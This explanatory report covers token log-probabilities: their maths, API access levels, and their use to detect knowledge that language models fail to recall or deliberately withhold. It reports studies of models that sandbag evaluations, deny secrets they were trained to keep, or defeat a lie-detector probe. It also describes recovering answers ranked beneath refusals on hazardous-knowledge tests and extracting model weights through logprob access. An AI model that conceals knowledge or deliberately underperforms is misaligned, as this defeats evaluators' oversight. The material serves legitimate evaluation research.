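# Token log-probabilities as evidence of suppressed knowledge and as a route to model theft

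## What a token log-probability is and who can see it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before it writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of one of those probabilities.

Most people who use a language model never see its token log-probabilities. Some companies return a few of them to programmers who use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Developers use them as a rough measure of confidence. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities or compliance with rules, can use them to look for knowledge missing from a model's written answers. Outsiders have also used them to copy part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language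 Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the weights of several OpenAI models. Weights are the learned numbers that define a model, and its owner often keeps them secret.

### From an internal vector to a written word

A model turns all the text so far into an internal vector, a list of a few thousand numbers whose length is called the hidden dimension. In the last step of the computation, a matrix of weights called the output layer turns this vector into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

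The vector is much shorter than the list of logits computed from it, which has one for each token in the vocabulary. In gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, the vector has 2,880 numbers and the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The output layer therefore has about 579 million weights. This difference in length makes it possible to extract the output layer.

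A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and exp(z) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The exponential makes all the values positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same amount to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities determine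 the logits only up to a shared constant. They do preserve the differences between logits. The log-probabilities of "all" and "the" differ by 0.3, as their logits do.

The software that runs the model then picks one token. Always taking the most likely one tends to produce generic and repetitive text, so the software more often draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax, controls how random the draw is. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next position.

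### Scores for tokens and for whole answers

A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative log-probabilities. For example, 0.90 becomes −0.11, 0.07 becomes −2.66 and 0.01 becomes −4.61. Raising e to the log-probability gives the original probability. Each drop of 1 in the log-probability divides the probability by about 2.7.

Logarithms are convenient because answers usually run to more than one token. The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. With logarithms the product becomes a sum:

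log P(answer | question) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token m)

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, includes a sample reply with its log-probabilities. The reply, "Hello! How can I assist you today?", is nine tokens long. The nine log-probabilities add up to about −0.41, so the model had roughly a two-in-three chance of writing exactly this reply. Most of the uncertainty is in the first token, "Hello", at −0.32. After "Hello", the remaining tokens are nearly certain. For example, " you" after "assist" has a log-probability of −0.000005.

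No term in the sum can be above zero, so each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, which biases comparisons toward short answers. A one-token answer with probability 0.50 scores −0.69. A five-token answer in which each token has probability 0.85 scores −0.81 and ranks lower, although each of its tokens was more likely. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a post by a group that maintains widely used testing software, describes this bias and one common remedy, dividing the sum by the number of tokens. The longer answer then ranks higher, with −0.16 per token against −0.69.

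*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* reports that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes another way to deal with length bias. The prompt lists the options under letters and the evaluator scores only the letters, so every option has about the same length. However, the model's input then includes the alternatives, which it does not when the evaluator scores each answer text separately. Evaluators therefore need to take some care before treating a sequence score as a measure of a model's knowledge.

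Log-probabilities can, however, also be computed for answers that the model never wrote. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, places the correct answer after the question as if the model had produced it, runs the model once over the combined text, and reads off the probability of each token. This requires more access than the usual commercial interface offers, since OpenAI's reference page lists log-probabilities only for the tokens in the model's own reply and the most likely alternatives to them.

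### What the written reply leaves out

A model's reply shows only the token chosen at each position, without the probabilities of the alternatives. In OpenAI's sample, "Hello" has a probability of 73%, and the runner-up, "Hi", has a log-probability of −1.32, or 27%. That leaves less than half a percent for the rest of the vocabulary. Someone who sees only the reply cannot tell this from a case where "Hello" had 99.9%. They could estimate the probabilities only by sending the same request many times and counting the results, and a token with probability 0.001 would appear about once in a thousand tries.

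Most interfaces that show log-probabilities show them for only the k most likely tokens at each position (the top k). OpenAI's page gives the maximum k as 20. If the token in the reply is not among the 20 most likely, the interface returns −9999 instead of its real log-probability. A token's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence, because the token may have ranked just below the top k or its probability may be practically zero.

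Every log-probability also depends on the text before the token, so a model doesn't assign a token one fixed probability. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should be a very likely token directly after the question. "Darwin" becomes the most likely token only at the next position, once "Charles" is part of the text.

The preceding text includes any instructions, and these can split the probabilities in ways that have little to do with the subject. OpenAI's guide *Using logprobs* (2023) asked a model to act as autocomplete for the fragment "My least favorite TV". The word "show" got 56% and "My" got 44%. "My" is an unlikely next word for that sentence, so the model could probably either continue the fragment or write the sentence out again from the start. The 56% would then reflect that choice of format as well as the choice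 of word. The same caution applies to a refusal. Once a reply has opened with "I am not sure", the list at the next position ranks continuations of those words and may not include the answer to the original question.

### Why developers want the numbers

Developers most commonly use log-probabilities for classification. They ask the model to label something, then compare the probabilities of the labels. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide to Google's version of the feature, gives the example "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The model labels it "Neutral", with a log-probability of −0.02, against −4.82 for "Positive" and −5.63 for "Negative". These correspond to probabilities of about 98%, 0.8% and 0.4%. A developer can accept only labels above a threshold such as 90%, and send a case to a human reviewer when the top two labels are close.

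A model can be highly confident in a wrong label. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model judged whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer certain questions. The article only partly covered two of the questions, and the model returned "False" for one with 99.14% probability and "True" for the other with 99.59%.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured how well log-probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. They graded 10,705 answers from one model with 2 billion parameters, nearly all to reading-comprehension questions. They used ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer scores above a randomly picked wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average log-probability over the answer's tokens scored 0.80, but the average over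 the whole output, which also contained formatting and a longer explanation, scored 0.64. A simple classifier that read the model's internal vector did better, at 0.87 to 0.88, while the model's stated confidence was close to guessing. These results suggest that log-probabilities carry real information about correctness if the evaluator knows which tokens to look at, and that the internal vector behind them carries more. The study tested only one small model on mostly one kind of question, so it gives little support for stronger conclusions.

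Some interfaces also let users change the logits through a setting called logit bias, which adds a number to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. OpenAI accepts values from −100, which effectively bans a token, to 100, which effectively forces it. In the four-word example, a bias of 1 on "the" would raise its probability from 0.33 to 0.57 and lower "all" from 0.44 to 0.28. Developers can use logit bias to keep a word out of a reply or to restrict a classifier to its permitted labels. An interface can offer logit bias without showing token probabilities, or the reverse. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) describes logit bias as write access to the model's distribution and token probabilities as read access.

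### Levels of access

How much a person can learn from a model depends on which of these quantities the company lets them see. From least to most:

| Level | What the user gets | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The chosen tokens | Black-box |
| Top-k logprobs | The k most likely tokens at each position, with their log-probabilities | Grey-box |
| All logits | A raw score for every token in the vocabulary | Grey-box |
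| Internal activations | The vectors that the model computes on the way to its logits | Grey-box or white-box |
| Weights | The model itself, to run, inspect and retrain | White-box |

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applies them to AI. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use grey-box for a wide range of access, from log-probabilities and logits to a view of some activations. They reserve white-box for evaluators who can also see gradients and alter the model's internal states.

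Comparing models is harder with only the top k tokens than with the full list. *Diff Mining* (2026) presents a method for finding what extra training changed in a model by comparing its next-token scores before and after. If the investigator sees only the top five tokens from each version, the two lists may have none in common, and the investigator has to fill in the missing values or take many more samples. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose interface returned every logit.

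A model's activations can hold information that its reply does not. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies models that keep a secret, in one case the user's gender. When asked "Just between us, what's my gender?", the model refused to answer, but its activations during the refusal showed strong signals for "female".

Access to the weights includes every kind of access above it in the table. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that someone who has the weights can always compute the log-probabilities. Anyone can therefore obtain them for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the company decides who can see them, and it can give evaluators different access from the public.

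That decision is hard because an evaluator can use log-probabilities to find out what a model withholds, and a competitor can use the same numbers to find out how the model is built. Charnock and colleagues argue that log-probabilities let evaluators estimate a model's capabilities directly instead of relying on repeated sampling. They also warn that someone with the same access may be able to work out the model's hidden dimension. The open questions are whether log-probabilities help evaluators enough to justify that risk, and whether a company can allow one use without the other.

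## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

A wrong answer or a refusal can have several causes. Suppose someone asks a model who wrote an obscure novel, and it gives a wrong name or replies "I am not sure". The model may lack the fact. It may have stored the fact in its weights but failed to retrieve it for this question. Or it may have the fact but not state it because of its training or instructions. A correct answer doesn't show that the model has the fact either, because the model could have guessed.

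Evaluators care which case they have. A model that lacks a dangerous piece of knowledge can't reveal it, while a model that only withholds it might do so in reply to a different prompt. Different observations separate each pair of cases:

| Which of these two? | What would separate them |
|---|---|
| Missing or not retrieved | Reasoning, a hint or the original source text brings out the answer much more often if the model has stored it |
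| Missing or suppressed | The answer appears once the instruction to withhold it is gone, or the fact shapes the model's other answers |
| Not retrieved or suppressed | Retrieval failures depend on how rare the fact is and how the question runs. Suppression depends on the topic, the instructions or the setting |
| Missing or guessed | The model lacks the fact in both cases. Over many questions, its correct answers are about as frequent as guessing would make them |
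| Not retrieved or guessed | A model with the fact keeps preferring the right answer to the alternatives when the wording or order changes. A guesser does not |
| Suppressed or guessed | With no reason to withhold, a model with the fact is right consistently. A guesser is right only some of the time |

### Facts that a model has stored but does not retrieve

One way to look for a stored fact is to make the question easier. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They counted the fact as stored if the model supplied the answer more than half the time, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the passage. They counted it as known only if the model also correctly answered four ordinary questions without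 the passage. Two of these questions gave the answer and asked for the subject.

Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read pages, but it directly recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

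Letting the models reason before they answered also helped. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This difference suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. It doesn't show whether a model had stored a particular fact, because a model can sometimes work out a fact it never stored, and a passage can make an answer easier to guess. The researchers tried to limit such guessing by choosing answers that the passage did not reveal.

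In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated many times. The model's accuracy on simple factual questions rose from 46% without reasoning to 55% with this filler. The filler contains no information about the answers, so the improvement had to come from what was already in the weights.

Hints are harder to interpret because they give away part of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open-weight models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Some of those corrections could be guesses, since someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it.

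To separate recognition from guessing, the researchers paired questions of the same type, such as two questions about places. For each question, they gave the model the first token of the correct answer and, in a separate run, the first token of the partner question's answer. They chose pairs for which the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities, and questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates. The four models in this test changed their answers about as often after the wrong token as after the right one, but they continued the right one more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. So the models recognized some correct answers they had not produced, but a good part of the benefit from a hint could still be guesswork.

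### Facts that a model has but withholds

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to use a fact in later tasks but to deny knowing it when asked directly. If the fact affects what a model does elsewhere, the model knows it, even if it denies this.

Multiple-choice scores can also reveal suppressed knowledge. With ten options, a model that knows nothing should get about 10% right, so one that scores far below that is probably identifying the right answers and avoiding them. Clinicians use the same logic to detect people who fake memory problems. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied it to three small models, using 500 questions in each of four subjects. When told to underperform deliberately, none of the models scored significantly below chance in any subject. Llama-3-8B moved many of its answers to options E and F, regardless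 of where the correct answer was. When Cacioli instead told the models to pick the least likely answer, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4%. It could avoid correct answers, but the instruction to underperform had not led it to do so. A score at or above chance therefore doesn't rule out suppression.

The pattern of a model's errors can also help distinguish suppression from failed retrieval. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. The method can flag a model that misses easy questions but gets hard ones right. This check caught 80–100% of the runs in which a model underperformed selectively, but only 35% of the runs in which it underperformed across the board. Comparing the model with its own past ability caught 84% of the across-the-board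 runs, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of all runs. The comparison needs a past record of honest answers, which an evaluator may not have for a model that has always withheld the same things.

An evaluator with access to a model's activations can look for the answer directly. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the internal vector at the end of each option. On questions that a model had answered correctly and honestly, Dingeto measured how the vector for the correct option differed from those for the wrong ones, then looked for the same difference when the model was hiding its answers. Across eight models instructed to deceive, the method picked out the concealed answer 70–87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it found the right option 28–40% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance.

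The method cannot distinguish knowledge that a developer has erased from knowledge the model never had, and Dingeto also trained a model that defeats it. The test for guessing that he used in his concealment detector is useful more widely. It counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options. With four options, a model that guesses at random would pass about one question in 256, and a model that always picks the same letter would pass none.

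### Knowledge as a ranking

These tests use different definitions of knowledge, and there is no agreed one. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) reviews five standard definitions from philosophy and includes a survey in which philosophers and computer scientists disagreed about both the definition and whether language models can know anything. Researchers therefore tend to pick a definition they can measure.

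A single answer is a poor measure, because it depends on the wording of the question and on luck in sampling. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* also reports that correct answers often rank highly beneath wrong or "unsure" replies. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge by the ranking instead. For one question, it pairs every correct answer with every plausible wrong answer and gives each answer a score computed from the model. Knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

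K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

A score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one gives K = 1, which the paper treats as full knowledge. Random scores give 0.5 on average. K resembles ROC-AUC, except that it compares only answers to the same question, so giving high scores to every answer on easy questions doesn't raise it.

Take the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, so both names are correct. Suppose a model gives five candidates these invented scores:

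| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | Yes | 0.60 |
| Jane Austen | No | 0.10 |
| Mary Ann Evans | Yes | 0.05 |
| Charlotte Brontë | No | 0.02 |
| Elizabeth Gaskell | No | 0.01 |

Two correct answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. The model ranks "George Eliot" above all three wrong answers, and "Mary Ann Evans" above Brontë and Gaskell but below Austen. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so K = 5/6, or about 0.83. The model would usually answer this question correctly, but it falls short of full knowledge because it ranks one correct name below a wrong one.

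K always depends on how one scores the answers. *Inside-Out* calls a score external if it uses only token probabilities, and tests three of them:

- The probability that the model writes the answer after the question.
- The same probability adjusted for the answer's length.
- The probability that the model calls the answer correct when a prompt shows it the question and the proposed answer. The paper calls this P(True).

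An internal score can also use the computation behind those probabilities. *Inside-Out* uses a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal vector and turns it into a probability that the answer is correct. The researchers ran each question and answer through the model, recorded the vector, and trained the classifier on examples labelled right or wrong.

By this definition, hidden knowledge is how much higher K is with the internal score than with the best external one. If a classifier put both of George Eliot's names above all three wrong answers, K would rise from 0.83 to 1, a relative gap of 20%. This narrow sense of "hidden" excludes an answer that never appears in a model's text but ranks first in its token probabilities, since an external score already finds it. The gap therefore measures what someone with log-probabilities would still miss.

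### How much the activations add

The experiment used the instruction-tuned versions of three open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each answered about 1,700 questions without any documents to consult. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which record label represents a musician. The researchers chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and each question usually has only one correct answer. For example, a person's spouse could be any of billions of people, whereas there are only about 200 capital cities to guess from.

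For each question, the researchers generated one answer by taking the model's most likely token at each step, then sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. If the reference answer was not among them, which happened for 64% of questions, they added it. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether each candidate matched the reference. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated that it was over 99% accurate. High accuracy was easier to reach because most candidates were obviously wrong, but the judge also did well at the harder task of identifying correct answers. At least 90% of the answers it accepted were correct, whereas exact matching would have missed most of the correct answers.

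The classifier gave a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so the average implies about 49% for Mistral. These are relative figures, so a gap of 50% could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

P(True) was the best external score in every comparison, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. People who have only a commercial interface usually can't get the probability of an answer the model did not write. But P(True) needs only the probabilities of two one-letter replies, and a list of the top 20 tokens would normally include both. For a model like Llama, P(True) would reveal most of what the classifier finds.

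For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, yet the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate. The share is 7.2% if we count only cases where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases. The judge marked about 311,000 answers to the spouse questions as wrong, or over 200 per question for each model, so a random ranking would rarely put the correct answer first.

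One question shows how the scores can disagree: "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
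| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **0.375** | **0.625** | **1** |

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but by the paper's definition it fully knew the answer, because the classifier ranked both correct names above all the wrong ones. However, the classifier gave "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right and scored "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". K depends only on the order of the answers, so a model can have "full knowledge" even when a correct answer scores barely higher than a wrong one.

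The practical gains were also smaller than the gap suggests. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, so the classifier still ranked a wrong answer first more than two-thirds of the time. Gemma had the largest gap in K, but choosing among its sampled answers raised its accuracy by only one percentage point.

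"Never produced" also applies only to short answers without reasoning. On the same four kinds of question, Gekhman and colleagues found that models using reasoning produced correct answers that repeated sampling without reasoning had missed. The study used other models and at most 100 samples, so it doesn't show that Gemma or Llama would have produced the missing answers with reasoning. But it makes it less likely that they could never produce such answers.

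### Where the definition comes under strain

A common name can rank highly for any question. If a model ranks Jane Austen highly whenever it is asked who wrote a nineteenth-century English novel, K falls for *Middlemarch* and rises for *Emma*, which Austen wrote, even if the model knows nothing about *Emma*. *Inside-Out* reduces this problem by choosing questions with many possible answers and by taking the wrong candidates from the model's own samples, which should include the names it ranks highly for any question. A high average K is then hard to reach through such names alone, but they could still explain a high K on a single question. An evaluator could check by scoring the same names after a different question, much as Sok and colleagues did with first tokens. If Austen also ranks first for *Middlemarch*, her rank for *Emma* is weak evidence that the model knows who wrote it.

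Classifiers can have the same weakness. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds that a model's internal signals of truth can come from the connection between question and answer or from the answer alone. The first kind dominates when the model knows the relevant facts, and the second when it doesn't. A high classifier score for an obscure fact may therefore reflect how the answer looks more than what the model knows about the question.

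Unusual phrasing causes the opposite error. A model may know that Mary Ann Evans wrote *Middlemarch* but rarely use that name for her, so the probability of writing it is low. In *Inside-Out*, adding a reference answer that the model had never written sometimes turned full knowledge into partial knowledge under this score, because the model had ranked only another wording of the same answer first. Adjusting for length doesn't solve this, and for the Volvo question it lowered K to 0.25. P(True) is less affected because the model has to judge the name but not produce it. The full definition also averages over wordings of the question, but the experiment used one wording of each to save computation.

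A third worry is that the classifier learned the facts from its training examples, in which case its results would reflect those examples instead of the model's knowledge. The researchers trained it on separate questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that the person in a training question was not the answer to a test question, or the reverse, because the classifier could otherwise have learned a marriage from one spouse and passed the test on the other. Halving the training set to 1,000 questions made little difference, which suggests that the classifier learned a general signal and not a list of facts.

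The training examples also matter. If most of the right answers came from questions the model knew and most of the wrong ones from questions it didn't, the classifier could learn to recognize familiar questions, which would not help it rank several answers to the same question. The researchers therefore used only questions the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a higher temperature. But the correct answer was then always the model's preferred one, so the classifier could have learned to favour likely text. The answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples are evidence against this, because the classifier ranked them first even though they were very unlikely text.

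It is less clear what general signal the classifier picks up. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true. Errors from strong learned associations look much like correct facts in the activations. BMW and "B58" may be such an association, though the classifier got that case right.

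The signal may not be specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On the full set of questions, classifiers using another model's activations did about as well as those using the model's own. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Where two models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. These classifiers were given only the question, while those in *Inside-Out* were also given the answer, so the result does not directly apply to *Inside-Out*. A useful check would be to test whether a classifier on Llama's activations can rank Gemma's answers as well as one on Gemma's own. If it can, a high K is little evidence of anything specific to Gemma.

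Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, raises the further possibility that such classifiers follow the model's own opinion of an answer. Lu collected correct answers that the model rejected when asked about them, and wrong answers that it endorsed. Directions in the activations that should have separated correct from incorrect answers often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones. Lu selected cases where the model was confident and its opinion conflicted with the truth, so the study doesn't show how common such cases are.

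*Inside-Out* could count such errors because it had the reference answers. An evaluator without them could mistake a model's confident false belief for a true fact it is hiding.

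## Reading an answer beneath a refusal

Log-probabilities let an evaluator see the answers that a model ranked below its refusal. This works best with multiple-choice questions, because the whole answer is a single letter.

### One question, then a hundred

Suppose an evaluator asks a question with four options and tells the model to reply with a letter. The model refuses instead, and its reply opens with "I". The interface returns these invented values for the first token:

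| First token | Probability | Log-probability | Share among the four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (opens the refusal) | 0.90 | −0.11 | none |
| B | 0.07 | −2.66 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.10 |

The four letters have a combined probability of 0.10. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.10 gives the last column, the chance of each letter if the reply has to be one of the four. Dropping the refusal does not change the letters' order or ratios, so B is still seven times as likely as any other option.

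The 0.70 describes how the model divides its probability among the letters, not the chance that B is correct. The model may give the highest probability to a wrong answer. Even if B is correct, a model that guessed would rank the right option first one time in four, so the evaluator needs many questions with known answers.

Suppose the model refuses 100 such questions, and the option it ranks highest is correct on 70 of them. Guessing would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. A score of 70 is more than ten standard deviations above that average, so luck can't explain it. But the model may know fewer than 70 of the answers, since a model that knew 60 and guessed the other 40 would also get about 70 right. The total also doesn't show which answers the model knew.

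A probability of 0.90 for the refusal is realistic. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, reports that Llama-3-8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its replies to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", with an average probability of 0.26.

In a free-form reply, the tokens ranked below the refusal are less useful. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined replies to questions from a test of hazardous knowledge. When Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse, it most often began with "The" (31%) or "To" (28%), and neither word reveals an answer. The study also found that the format of the question, more than its subject, determined whether the model moved toward an answer or a refusal. A model that refuses an open question may therefore answer the multiple-choice version, so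 there is no need to examine lower-ranked tokens.

### What the list adds to repeated sampling

If the probability of a refusal is 0.90, an evaluator could find the most likely answer beneath it without log-probabilities. Sending the same question 100 times at temperature 1 would produce about 90 refusals, seven Bs, and one each of A, C and D.

Sampling takes many queries when the refusal is nearly certain. Suppose the refusal has a probability of 0.9999 and the letters share the rest in the same proportions as before, so that B has a probability of 0.00007 and each other letter has 0.00001. B would appear about once in 14,000 samples, and the evaluator would need about 43,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. One appearance would still not show that B ranks above the other letters. A single list of log-probabilities would give −9.57 for B and −11.51 for each of the others, from which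 the evaluator could again calculate B's share as 0.70.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used log-probabilities for this reason in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They also caution that the probability of one exact output may not reflect how often the model gives the same information in other words.

Sampling can also miss most of the alternatives. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to name a single destination for flights from one airport. They asked 300 times and got only two different answers.

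However, a list shows B only if B ranks within the top k, and the many ways to open a refusal, such as "Sorry", "As" or "Unfortunately", can fill those places. If "I" is at the top, nineteen other tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each would push a less likely B off a list of 20. If all four letters were missing, the evaluator couldn't rank them.

### From a ranking to knowledge

The step from "B ranks highest" to "the model knows the answer" depends on three premises:

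1. The interface reports the model's own probabilities.
2. The correct answer outranks wrong answers that are equally plausible.
3. Guessing, the order of the options and the wording of the question do not explain its rank.

The interface may not return the model's own probabilities if a separate filter blocks the reply or the company changes the numbers first. Some interfaces may return no probabilities at all. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a model that returns probabilities for a list of choices. The model refused 11.7% of about 168,000 lists and yes/no questions, and its refusals included neither probabilities nor a reason.

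An evaluator can check the reported probabilities by sampling. If the interface reports 0.07 for B, then 1,000 samples at temperature 1 should contain about 70 Bs, and a count outside the range 54–86 would be suspicious. Checking a probability of 0.00007 this way would take far too many samples, so the evaluator has to assume that an interface accurate for likely tokens is also accurate for unlikely ones.

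The most probable letter also has to match the answer the model would write, and in older chat models it often did not. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the letter that had the highest first-token probability to the answer the model then wrote. For Llama-2-7B the two differed on 51% of questions, partly because of refusals. The written answers were right 41.0% of the time and the first-token letters 34.9%. *Look at the Text* (2024) found a gap of 20 percentage points for Gemma-7B but less than half a point for Mistral-7B. In these cases the letters understated what the models could do. To check a newer model, an evaluator can compare the letters with the written answers on questions the model does not refuse.

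Some option letters are also words. "A" can open a sentence, which would inflate the score of option A. In a ten-option test, "I" is both the ninth option and the usual first word of a refusal.

The second premise requires wrong options that are of the same kind as the right one and about as familiar. If a question asks for a novelist and three of the four options are physicists, the model can pick the right name without knowing who wrote the book. The evaluator can control for this by showing the model the options without the question. If it still picks the right one 40 times out of 100, the evaluator should compare the 70 with 40 instead of 25. The result would still be about six standard deviations above the new baseline.

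Rotating the options tests whether their order explains the result. The evaluator asks the question four times, putting each answer under a different letter each time, and averages each answer's share. Suppose the model always gives B a share of 0.70 and each other letter 0.10, regardless of which answers they label. The correct answer then averages 0.25, the same as guessing. If the model assigns a high share to the correct answer under every letter, the average stays well above 0.25.

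Asking each question in several ways controls for wording, since a real preference for an answer should hold across paraphrases. The instructions also need to be varied, because a prompt that invites the model to say "unsure" changes how often it refuses.

Passing all these controls would show that the model has learned many of the answers it refused to give, but not why it refused.

### Correct answers ranked below "unsure"

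The largest set of measurements comes from *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The researchers tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Mistral families. They drew questions from DBpedia (general facts taken from Wikipedia), IMDB (films) and GoodReads (books). They prompted the models to answer in as few words as possible and to say "unsure" if they didn't know.

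The paper's measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the k most likely tokens:

Hits@k = (questions with the correct answer among the top k tokens) / (all questions)

In one example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. In two others, Llama-3-8B replies "unsure" while the correct answer, or part of it, is the second most likely token.

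On questions about the most popular tenth of DBpedia's subjects, Llama-3-8B had a Hits@k of 48% at k = 5, 61% at k = 10, 83% at k = 50 and 91% at k = 100. (The paper's main text gives 57.9% for k = 5, which does not match its detailed results.) The researchers conclude that models know much more than their answers show.

These figures probably overstate how often the correct answer appears among the listed tokens. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer. If the answer is "George Eliot", then "George" counts even if the model was about to write "George Orwell", and so does "Geography". In a list of 100 tokens, some matches will be accidental. The paper reports no control for this, such as counting how often a wrong answer of the same kind appears in the same list.

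The results for rare subjects suggest that accidental matches are common at large k. On the book questions, Llama-3-8B's Hits@5 was 30.5% for the most popular subjects and 16.3% for the least popular. Models usually know less about obscure books, so a measure of knowledge should show a gap like this. At k = 100, however, the scores were 67.8% and 65.6%, so most of the matches gained by lengthening the list had little to do with how well known the book was.

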